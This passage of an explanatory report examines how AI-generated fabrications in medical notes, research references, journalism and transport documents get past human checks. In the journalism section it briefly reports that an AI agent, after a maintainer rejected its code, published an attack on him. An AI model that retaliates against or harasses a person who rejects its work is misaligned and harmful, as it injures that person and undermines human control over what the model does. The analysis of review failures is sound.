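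O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures appear to be shares of notes, in which case about one in 13 still had a significant error after review. Review may work less well for ambient scribes, because speech recognition alone often leaves garbled words that attract attention, whereas a language model tends to turn them into sensible sentences. Editing each draft also took clinicians in a simulation an average of 4.5 minutes, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

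Omissions are particularly hard to catch because nothing in a draft note alerts the doctor to a symptom it left out. To notice the omission, the doctor has to recall the conversation, decide what mattered and check that the note includes it.

Software can also record missing information as a finding. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test in which an AI scribe with a camera recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. Unlike a blank field, that entry suggests that someone asked about allergies.

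Human notes have many gaps too. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that 50.5% of the patient problems nurses discussed aloud were not written down. They also report that, in a direct comparison, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. A clinic that adopts an AI scribe may therefore have fewer omissions and more fabrications in its records. Whether that makes the records safer depends on how serious each kind of error is and how many the clinic's doctors catch.

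### How a false entry becomes a source

If the doctor in the Davis pilot had signed the note with the false diabetes diagnosis, the diagnosis could have appeared in three documents on the same day, because many AI scribes can also produce a patient letter and a referral from the same recording. A specialist who compared the referral with the record would have found that they agreed, because both repeated the same mistake.

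At the patient's next visit, a scribe that uses the existing record might add diabetes to the new draft even if nobody mentioned it. Guo and colleagues found some evidence of this. Clinicians in their study deleted symptoms that appeared to come from earlier context and had no support in the current visit. Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians miss such details.

The second doctor is less able to catch a false diagnosis than the first, who heard the original conversation. The record would appear to confirm the diagnosis, and there may be no recording to check it against. Products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but also removes the best evidence against a false entry.

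If a summarising tool such as Annie then read the record, it could report the diabetes exactly as recorded. A test that compared the summary with the record would find no fabrication, because the error would already be in the record.

Even when someone catches the error, as the nurse did in the London case, correcting the current record may not correct old letters or copies held by other clinics. A later reader or model could repeat the diagnosis from any of them.

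### Fabricated references in medical papers

Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish one of his papers. A few weeks after he submitted it, the journal asked about a reference, which the tool had made up. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that this embarrassment prompted Topaz to find out how common the problem was.

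He and his colleagues published the results in a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, their automated system scanned about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access collection of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research. Among 97.1 million verifiable references, the team identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

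Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers therefore rose tenfold. The 12-fold rise that the audit team reported seems to count fabricated references rather than affected papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

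Most of these papers had only one or two fabricated references, though in one, 18 of 30 were fake. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles, which summarise research, than in other papers.

The audit can't show that AI caused the increase. Practical Neurology lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as other possible causes. But the steepest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, so AI is a likely cause of much of the increase. The count is probably too low, because the team excluded references without PubMed identifiers. They also estimated how many of the flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references the system missed.

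Authors can introduce fabricated references even when they have read the real sources. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) describes an article on wildlife disease policy whose lead author used ChatGPT to format and update the references just before submission. The original list was accurate, so checking it before this step would have revealed no errors. ChatGPT then replaced some entries with fakes, including a paper dated 2026 in an article published in March 2024.

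A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real. When researchers asked GPT-4o, an older model, for literature reviews on three mental health conditions, 35 of its 176 references were fabricated. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that 33 of the 35 came with a DOI, a permanent link to a publication, and that 21 of those links led to real papers on unrelated subjects. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, so a reviewer who tested the model only on depression would have overestimated its reliability.

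Topaz worries that fabricated references will reach patients through systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, and then through the clinical guidelines based on them. The University of Eastern Finland says some of the fake references found in one paper already appear in such reviews. A nonexistent trial has no results to extract, so it should be difficult to include in a review's calculations. A review could more easily cite it to support a claim in the introduction or discussion, which other authors then repeat. Invalid references do get copied in computer science, where *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found the same one in as many as 16 papers.

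Real references can mislead readers too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical writing with their cited sources. They found errors in 16.9% of claims, and in 8.0% the source did not support the claim or the author seriously misrepresented the source. The error rate had not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s.

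The audit found about one nonexistent reference in every 24,000 it could check, while the older studies found a major citation error in roughly one claim in 12. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but unsupported claims are clearly the more common problem. They are also harder to find, because looking up the cited paper's title does not reveal them. Mohammad Hosseini, a research integrity specialist at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations to real papers are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

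Editors and researchers disagree about what to do with affected papers. Two former editors of medical journals argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract them, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references were central to its conclusions, and would correct the rest. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* similarly limits misconduct to citations that function as data. Topaz's approach is more proportionate for a single fabricated reference, but it requires someone to read each paper and decide how much its conclusions depended on the fabricated references.

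### Why peer reviewers rarely open references

Journals usually ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. The best evidence on how these reviewers treat references comes from computing. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more. In the survey, 87.7% said lack of time made it difficult to check whether references supported an author's claims. Reviewers also reported trouble finding the relevant passage in the source (63.1%), not knowing the field well enough (43.3%) and not always being able to access the source (40.4%).

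Many reviewers also don't see checking references as their job. Those interviewed focused first on whether the research was new, and some considered the references the author's responsibility. They generally trusted references until they found a mistake. Of the six conferences whose reviewer guidelines Fang and colleagues examined, only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and it didn't specify how many or which ones.

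Few of the researchers who received the survey completed it, and those interested in citations may have been more likely to do so. The smaller survey by Xu and colleagues had similar results, with 76.7% of reviewers saying they did not check references thoroughly. The real share of reviewers may be higher, because people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys. Among authors, 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

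Medical reviewers may be more careful, but they would find few fabrications by checking references. The papers in the Lancet audit had an average of about 39 verifiable references each. At the rate of affected papers in early 2026, a reviewer who looked up every reference would check about 10,800 for each affected paper found. At a minute per reference, that would take 180 hours and show only whether the sources existed.

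When reviewers do check references, they concentrate on those that matter most to the paper's argument. Reviewers surveyed by Fang and colleagues reported checking references for methods and comparisons more widely than references for background. This is a sensible use of limited time, but fabricated background references get little scrutiny, and other authors may later copy them.

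## Invented quotes, sources and authors in journalism

Newsrooms use AI tools to summarise documents, pull out quotations and polish drafts, and they expect reporters and editors to catch the tools' errors. But editors, like peer reviewers, open few of the sources behind a text. In several well-documented cases, a fabrication reached readers because the people who handled the article assumed someone else had checked it against the original source.

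### Which step compares the text with its source

An article usually begins when an editor assigns it to a staff reporter or accepts a freelancer's proposal, or pitch. The reporter interviews people, reads documents, takes notes and writes a draft. An editor then asks questions and requests changes, and a copy editor corrects the language. Other outlets may also buy the article and run it, which is called syndication.

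Someone can verify a quotation only by comparing it with the recording, document or speech it came from. Reporters should do this as they take notes, but whether anyone does it again depends on the publication. In *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking*, Borel distinguishes a magazine model of checking, a newspaper model and a hybrid of the two. Broadly, magazines that can afford it have a fact-checker who didn't work on the draft compare it line by line with the reporter's material. Newspapers have less time, so they mostly make reporters responsible for their own facts and rely on editors to question anything that looks wrong. An editor who reads a draft without its sources can notice a contradiction or an unlikely number, but will seldom notice a false quotation that sounds like something the speaker would say.

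Some articles don't seem to get a careful final read. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for the trade publication Press Gazette, describes a Telegraph article from May 2026 with a stray paragraph, apparently a chatbot's editing suggestion, that offered "two additional subheads" to maintain an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". Anyone who read that far would have noticed it, so probably nobody read the final version before it went online.

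### When a summary becomes a quotation

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used programming library. He had rejected code from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article quoted him as warning that false content can become "part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh responded in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had never written the words the site attributed to him.

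Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces the explanation by Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. He was working from bed with a fever and wanted an AI tool to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's blog. The tool would not process the post, which described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he put in his notes as a quotation and copied into the draft without checking it against the blog. His co-author trusted that the quotations were accurate. The blog post was only a couple of pages long, so checking would have taken minutes.

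Shambaugh had instead guessed that a chatbot made up something plausible after failing to open his site, which blocks AI programs from reading it. If Edwards's account is right, the chatbot had the full text and still produced inaccurate quotations.

Shambaugh and the site's readers noticed the false quotations quickly, and Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site later fired Edwards.

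The Belgian journalist Peter Vandermeersch made a similar mistake over several months. He had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, before taking up a Mediahuis fellowship, where he wrote about journalism and AI. *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that the freelancer Menno van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter. Seven of the people Vandermeersch had quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements, according to Euronews (2026).

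Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and presented as direct quotes what should have been paraphrase. Emily Bell, a Columbia University professor and one of the people he quoted, disputes this explanation. She searched for anything she had said that could have been the basis for the remark about "immersive" understanding attributed to her, and found nothing to paraphrase. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* raises the question of whether the tools invented direct speech or he added the quotation marks himself. Adding them himself would be a further failure, but in either case he would have discovered the problem by opening the original reports.

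Late in 2025, Vandermeersch realised that two articles contained AI-generated quotations, but he left them uncorrected until NRC published its findings on 19 March 2026. Like the summariser in the London surgery, he had noticed a fault without making sure that the corrected version replaced it. Mediahuis newspapers had republished some of the posts, and Democrat Online's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) reports that the company removed eight articles from its Irish site.

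A month later, on 14 April, The New York Times quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" and saying that they should resign their seats that night. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had not checked it. Poilievre had actually said, in a different speech, that voters should be able to petition to remove such politicians. The false quotation changed both his proposal and his tone. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* says that a reader appears to have questioned the quotation on social media the day after publication. The Times corrected it on 1 May.

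Tobitt reports that a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and invented experts and quotations instead. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations.

In all four cases, a later editor would have had trouble finding the error from inside the newsroom, because the notes contained the same error as the draft, just as a referral and a medical record can contain the same false diagnosis. The editor would have had to check the original blog or speech, or ask the person quoted.

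### Five rounds of editing

Book publishers have more time than newspapers to check a text, but they can still miss false quotations. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects what people believe, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Five days after it was published in May 2026, a New York Times reporter asked Rosenbaum about one of its quotations. The newspaper then found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it examined. Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth* that he found 26 faulty quotations in the book, including that one.

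The Times article, which the Miami Herald ran as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, shows how much these errors differed. The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the lines about AI that Rosenbaum's book attributed to her. Meredith Broussard of New York University had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. A quotation attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre began with his real words and continued with words he did not recognise, although he found the idea consistent with his work.

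A web search would have found no original for the lines attributed to Swisher, but it would have seemed to confirm Broussard's quotation. An editor who searched for only the first half of McIntyre's would have found that too. An editor could catch all three errors only by checking each full quotation against the source the book named.

Rosenbaum says he and his editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read cleanly. The number of tracked changes shows how much work went into the text but not how many sources anyone opened. Doctors in the experiment on patient messages also edited faulty drafts and left the errors in.

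Rosenbaum also says that AI altered some quotations while he was using it to refine the language during editing. An editor could then have verified a quotation in the second round and passed a false version in the fifth, much as with the references in the wildlife disease article. This is his own account, and he has an interest in presenting the process as diligent. But if it is even partly right, checking quotations before the last use of AI offers little protection.

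AI editing tools can also insert text from other writers' published work. A freelance critic for the New York Times used an AI tool on his draft of a book review, and the tool added material from a Guardian review of the same book. Neither he nor the paper noticed until a reader pointed out the resemblance. A fact-check might not have caught the copying, since the copied material could have been accurate.

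Reporters can miss errors in AI versions of their own articles. The US newspaper group McClatchy has a tool that rewrites stories for different audiences, and the original reporters review the result. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a rewritten Sacramento Bee article about sexual assault allegations against a politician, in which one sentence confused the experiences of different women and the reporters missed the error. McClatchy said instead that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The paper changed the line but published no correction.

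### Writers nobody had met

In these cases, a real journalist made a mistake with an AI tool. Editors can also miss fabrications in work by people who use AI to deceive them.

In 2025, Wired accepted a pitch from a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry in online spaces such as the game Minecraft. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that the writer answered the editor's notes promptly and raised no suspicion until after publication, when she failed to supply the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. A closer look at the details and more correspondence convinced Wired that the story was an AI fabrication.

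Wired admitted that the article did not get a proper fact-check or a second edit from a more senior editor, though first-time contributors should generally get both. The people in the article seem to have left no trace online, so a fact-checker who asked for their phone numbers would probably have stopped its publication.

Wired withdrew its article in May, but other outlets kept theirs online until August. The pattern came to light after Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, received a pitch from Blanchard about Gravemont, a supposed former mining town in Colorado. The Mill reports that he looked the town up, found that it did not exist and contacted Press Gazette. After *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported the pattern, Business Insider investigated its other contributors and removed 38 essays in total because of doubts about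 their authorship or accuracy.

Several editors had already turned Blanchard down. One asked for a reporting plan and, as an example, described a hypothetical person she might interview. Blanchard replied that she would speak to that person. Another editor found that she had pasted her name onto other people's academic papers, but said he might have believed her if he had seen her bylines in well-known publications.

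On 7 April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an opinion column about the gig economy by another invented writer. Its opinion editor suspected nothing until the author sent an invoice under a different name. In his account for the site, he says he found that the links in the author's email signature were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. He then checked other recent submissions from new writers and discovered many more AI-generated columns by people who did not exist. A phone call to the author might have exposed the deception, but a second reading would hardly have helped, because he had already read the column and found it unremarkable.

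Some fabrications in freelance work go undetected for much longer. In late 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown of the Toronto magazine The Local grew suspicious of a pitch from a writer using the name Victoria Goldiee and contacted people she had quoted elsewhere. Several denied speaking to her. Four publications, including the Guardian, then removed her articles, one of which dated from 2024. Hune-Brown thought her pitch and emails showed signs of AI use, but that is harder to establish than the false quotations, since people also invented quotations long before chatbots.

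A smaller Toronto magazine, The Grind, caught fabrications before printing them. Its editors noticed that a writer who described the interiors of two local restaurants lived outside Canada. They checked the other articles they had commissioned and strongly suspected that seven were AI-written. When they asked for contact details, some writers supplied false phone numbers and addresses. The magazine had to delay the issue, which is serious for a small publication but less damaging than a retraction.

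### Invented experts

Real reporters can also quote people who do not exist. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) investigated "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and the resident expert of a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. She had appeared in the media more than 30 times in recent months, advising on topics such as sunlight, grief and retirement. Waugh found no sign of her practice and no proof that she existed, and her portrait appeared to be AI-generated. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her profile after finding that her details were false.

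A reporter who compared such an article with the expert's email would find every quotation accurate. The reporter would have to check that the expert exists, and searching for her name could mislead, since the results would include Forbes and Vice. In April 2025, Press Gazette exposed a trade in dubious experts, whom companies were apparently using to win links from news sites and rise in Google's search results. Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories, but invented experts were still appearing in major outlets more than a year later.

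Even an official source can publish a fabrication. In May 2026, at least seven news outlets, including the Telegraph, the Mirror and the New York Post, published a picture of Thai policemen who had supposedly gone undercover in drag. Somebody had used AI to add the costumes. The picture came from a police station's Facebook page, so tracing it to its origin would only have made it look more trustworthy.

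### A supplement that no newsroom edited

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that included a list of 15 recommended books. Only five of them existed, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. The others were plausible titles attributed to real authors, such as *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer had carried the same list the previous Thursday.

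The freelancer Marco Buscaglia had compiled the list with AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he did not double-check the results. He sold the list to King Features, a syndication company, which says he didn't disclose his use of AI. King Features licensed the supplement to newspapers. The Sun-Times' circulation department bought it, and the newsroom never reviewed it. Fast Company Middle East reports that the paper's chief executive, Melissa Bell, had approved such inserts, assuming they had adequate editorial review.

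The list passed through a writer, a syndicator and two newspapers, and apparently nobody looked up the books. Buscaglia's explanation, in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, is that papers trust the content they buy to be accurate. A newspaper saves money on syndicated content because it doesn't have to repeat the work, but the arrangement fails if the seller also assumes that the writer's work is accurate.

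Checking the list against a library catalogue would have exposed the ten false titles in perhaps a quarter of an hour. Another article in the supplement, about hammocks, used journal references that were evidently fictitious or impossible to verify, according to 404 Media's findings in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

### Who found the errors

| Publication | Who found the error | How long it took | What the publisher did |
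|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | The misquoted man and readers | Withdrawn the same day | Removed the article and apologised |
| Vandermeersch's newsletter and Mediahuis sites | A freelance journalist | Up to about five months | Removed republished articles and suspended him |
| New York Times | Apparently a reader, within a day | 17 days to correction | Replaced the quotation and added a note |
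| *The Future of Truth* | A newspaper reporter | Five days to the first query | Corrected quotations in a new edition |
| Wired | Staff, after a payment problem | Withdrawn within the month | Replaced the article with a note |
| Mississippi Free Press | The editor, after an invoice | Withdrawn within the month | Replaced the column with a note |
| Chicago Sun-Times | Readers | Two days | Removed the section and waived the charge for that edition |

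Nobody found the error by editing the text in any of these seven cases. People outside the publication found five, and the other two came to light because a payment system needed the writer's real name, which served as an independent check although nobody had designed it as an editorial one.

Editors do catch some false quotations before publication, but such cases, like that of The Grind, become public only if the editors choose to talk about them. The table suggests that publishers depend on luck when editing fails, since Shambaugh happened to read the article about himself and Allende's readers happened to know her books.

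Corrections also reach fewer places than the error did. An online correction cannot change the print edition, where the Times ran the false Poilievre quotation on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

### More articles and the case for supervised AI

AI tools let one person produce far more text than before, which leaves less time to check each article. The business site Quartz is an extreme example. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one writer's name on 8 October 2026 and estimated the writer's daily output at around 20,000 words. In an eight-hour day, 52 articles would allow about nine minutes to find, produce and check each one. Most of the site's AI-assisted content was rewritten from other sources, and this pace would leave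 little time to open them, though it doesn't prove that the articles contain fabrications.

An editor at a British tabloid told City AM (*Mass hallucinations*) that AI-generated pitches arrive in "a blizzard". A magazine editor who had dealt with Blanchard said that shrinking budgets have left fewer freelancers who can report a story well, so editors are tempted to give an exciting pitch the benefit of the doubt.

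Many editors nevertheless want to keep AI tools and supervise them. One newsroom leader interviewed by CJR about AI guidelines favoured using the tools to analyse large datasets, speed up research and automate routine tasks, as long as nothing is published without human oversight. McClatchy argues that its rewriting tool gives journalists more time for original reporting. CJR replies that the tool has created new work, because reporters must now check machine-written versions for errors they would never have introduced themselves. Neither side gives figures for the time saved or spent.

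The Irish Times considers it unrealistic, and probably undesirable, to keep AI out of journalism entirely. That seems right when AI helps a reporter find something and the reporter then reads the original. A tool that points to the relevant page of an 800-page report can save hours, and the reporter can copy the quotation from that page. Screening tools that direct a doctor to one spot on an image work in a similar way. A reporter who asks AI to supply the quotation saves a few more minutes but skips the step in which they would have seen the real words.

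Human oversight is a vague requirement, though, since people oversaw nearly all of the articles described here. Ars Technica, Mediahuis and Berlingske also had rules that forbade what their journalists did. At another Danish newspaper, Politiken, the rules required human approval of AI-generated fact boxes, and the paper had built a tool that drew on its own archive. Someone used an open AI tool instead, and the paper published unchecked false claims about an author's prizes and books.

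Some publications have more specific rules for handling AI output. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* treats it as unvetted source material, which reporters already know to confirm before printing, as they would an anonymous tip. Ars Technica now goes further and forbids staff to use AI to generate, extract or summarise anything an article attributes to a named source, even as a paraphrase. This rule would have prevented the Shambaugh error if Edwards had followed it. It may also rule out some harmless searches, but an editor can enforce it more easily than a general duty to be careful.

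A publisher's claim that editors reviewed an AI-generated article may be inaccurate. Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, ran AI-generated articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. After the broadcaster VRT asked about the articles, they carried a notice saying that the editorial team had reviewed and edited the text. But an executive told VRT that the articles were part of a test and had received no editorial review.

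### What a list of scandals leaves out

Nobody can work out from these cases how often journalists miss fabrications, because publishers rarely disclose how many articles were written with AI and nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered. Ten exposed cases in a month could mean that there were ten fabrications and all were found, or that there were a thousand and readers found only 1% of them.

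The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. A prominent journalist can deny a false quotation attributed to her, but one attributed to an unnamed official may never be discovered. A reporter who covers AI and is fooled by it, or a book about truth that contains invented quotations, also makes a better news story than a wrong date in a council report. Press Gazette's own reporters found several of the cases on its list by looking for them. A longer list in 2026 than in 2024 could therefore reflect more fabrications, more AI use with the same rate of error, or more people checking.

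Systematic audits give better evidence because they also count the sound articles. In January 2023, the technology site CNET re-examined all 77 financial articles it had produced with an in-house AI tool and issued corrections on 41 (53%). Editors had written the outlines and then expanded and edited the drafts, so the errors had survived review. CNET said only a small number of articles needed substantial correction, and others had minor faults such as incomplete company names. Van den Bos's examination of Vandermeersch's newsletter found problems in 28% of posts.

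Both audits began after someone had found an error, which makes a high rate more likely. By contrast, Ars Technica found no additional problems in its recent work, and the New York Times found none in earlier reviews by the critic who had used AI. CNET's tool is also several years old, and the site did not publish a matching audit of articles written without AI. Reporters also make mistakes with names and numbers, so without that comparison it is impossible to tell how many of the 41 corrected errors AI caused.

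The journalists in the EBU and BBC study knew that they were assessing AI assistants and had instructions to look for faults, so the results describe the assistants' answers. The study didn't test how many of the same faults those journalists would catch in a colleague's draft an hour before a deadline.

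## AI-generated text and images in transport

Transport organisations encounter AI-generated content in safety documents, in live operations such as air traffic control, and in reports from outside. Several people may sign off a false figure in a maintenance instruction before a mechanic follows it, which is when it can do harm. The time and means available for checking differ greatly between the three settings. A lawyer reviewing a draft regulation may have weeks and a library, a pilot may have only seconds, and a railway controller who receives a picture of a broken bridge can send someone to look at it.

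### Drafting safety rules with Gemini

In December 2025, the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. The department's responsibilities include rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees.

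Officials argue that the plan would speed up the writing of complex rules, which can take months or years. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wants to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. The presenter at the demonstration estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Faster rulemaking could improve safety, since outdated rules stay in force until they are replaced. It could also leave time for careful checking, because a 20-minute draft would use almost none of the 30 days.

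Zerzan's other remarks make a slow review seem unlikely. According to notes of a January meeting, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and "We're flooding the zone." The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. With more drafts and fewer people, the department has less time for each draft, just as the Quartz writer who published 52 articles in a day had little time for each article.

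At the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public document that sets out an agency's planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule. People who write such notices for a living could spot that gap immediately, but they would find it much harder to spot one invented accident statistic among twenty.

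Three people at the demonstration said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations, because staff would deal with them. One employee concluded that their future job would be to "proofread this machine product". Staff objected that writing rules takes expertise in the subject and in existing law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

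The plan's main weakness is its reliance on proofreading. Proofreaders look for faults that are visible on the page, and an invented statistic usually isn't. Agencies use the preambles of these documents to explain why a rule is needed, often with accident counts and cost estimates, though the presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into them as "word salad". Readers use these figures to judge whether the rule is justified, and language models are most likely to make up rare, specific facts of this kind.

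Some outside experts thought the tool could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it was worth trying, but with a lot of scepticism.

It is unclear how far the plan will go. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two of the administration's senior technology officials doubted this, and one thought it was mostly marketing. By July 2026 the debate had spread beyond transport, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported rising concern that AI could make federal agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

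### How an invented figure could pass several readers

Suppose an airline uses a language model to turn a long repair manual into a job card, the list of steps a mechanic follows. For one bolt, the manual refers the reader to a separate table for the tightening torque. The model doesn't have the table, so it writes a made-up value, "45 newton metres".

A technical writer checks the card's layout. An engineer reads the steps and finds a torque of 45 reasonable for a bolt of that size. A quality manager confirms that the card has a revision number and a signature. The mechanic tightens the bolt to 45, and an inspector confirms the torque with another wrench.

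Five people have now handled the figure without opening the table. The inspector's check is less independent than it looks. Although it involves a real bolt on a real aircraft, it compares the bolt with the card, so it can only show that the mechanic followed the card.

In this example, all five readers rely on the same card, so the error gets past them every time. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching it, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time. A sixth reader relying on the card would also miss it, but a person with the table would catch it.

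US agencies normally publish proposed rules for comment, a safeguard that job cards lack. Airlines, manufacturers and unions employ people with the knowledge and motive to read these proposals closely. They would probably object within days to an unworkable inspection interval, but might not object to a wrong accident count in the preamble if nobody's costs depended on it. Once the rule is final, companies copy its figures into their own manuals, and the copies then seem to confirm one another, much as a referral can seem to confirm a false diagnosis in a patient's record.

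People have exploited this trust in paperwork without AI. Aircraft parts come with a release certificate, in which an approved organisation states that the part is fit to fly. Buyers rely on the certificate because they often can't judge a part's history by looking at the part. AOG Technics, a parts broker in London, sold engine parts with forged certificates. Many of the parts were for the CFM56, an engine found on older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Maintenance companies fitted the parts, and several large airlines flew with them.

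In 2023, engineers at the Portuguese airline TAP became suspicious of a part that looked more worn than its certificate implied. They asked Safran, the French manufacturer that had supposedly issued the certificate, and Safran found that it was forged. A search then traced suspect parts to more than 100 engines, and airlines had to ground aircraft to replace the parts.

A mechanic reading a job card with an AI-generated error is in much the same position as someone buying a part with forged paperwork, although a language model, unlike a forger, doesn't intend to deceive. Both have a document in the right format and little reason to contact its source. TAP's engineers had a worn part that didn't match its paperwork, but a mechanic given an invented torque value has no such clue unless the bolt breaks.

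### What models know about regulations and maintenance

How often a model would put a wrong figure in such a document depends partly on its knowledge of the field. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations, aviation regulations and related subjects. In June 2026, the best of 44 models, GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly. Aviation professionals who took an informal quiz at a conference scored around 95%, but they were few and self-selected, so the 12-point gap is only a rough estimate.

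Questions on US regulations were by far the hardest of the large categories. Models got 53% of them wrong on average, compared with 23% for ground operations. Brooker and Hughes suggest that international material is more common in the models' training data, though US regulations are also freely available online. Brooker and Hughes corrected the answer key on two questions where nearly all the models disagreed with it and the regulation showed the models were right.

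Four other questions refer to a diagram that the models never received. Brooker and Hughes kept them as an especially hard test, because a model can answer them correctly by inferring what the diagram probably shows. Such inference is harmless in a quiz, but a diagram reconstructed this way in a safety document would be a fabrication.

Maintenance questions seem to be harder still, though the available results are older. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nearly 8,000 multiple-choice questions, such as where on the aircraft a particular electrical component is installed. The best model, from July 2025, got 69% right. The top score was 82% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320, one of the world's most common airliners, but below 60% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. This gap is consistent with models being least reliable on facts that rarely appear in their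 training text. An airline that tested a model on its A320s could therefore greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on a rarer aircraft.

None of these scores measures how often models fabricate, and the origin of one published fabrication rate is unclear. *Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) states that even language models adapted to a specialist domain hallucinate in 15% to 25% of answers to technical queries, inventing regulations and aircraft limits. It cites a 2024 article by Miller and Zhao in the journal *Safety Science*, but web searches do not find that article. The article may still exist, or the reference may be garbled, as references often were long before AI. Without the original study, readers cannot tell which models were tested or what counted as a hallucination, so the figure is of no use for planning.

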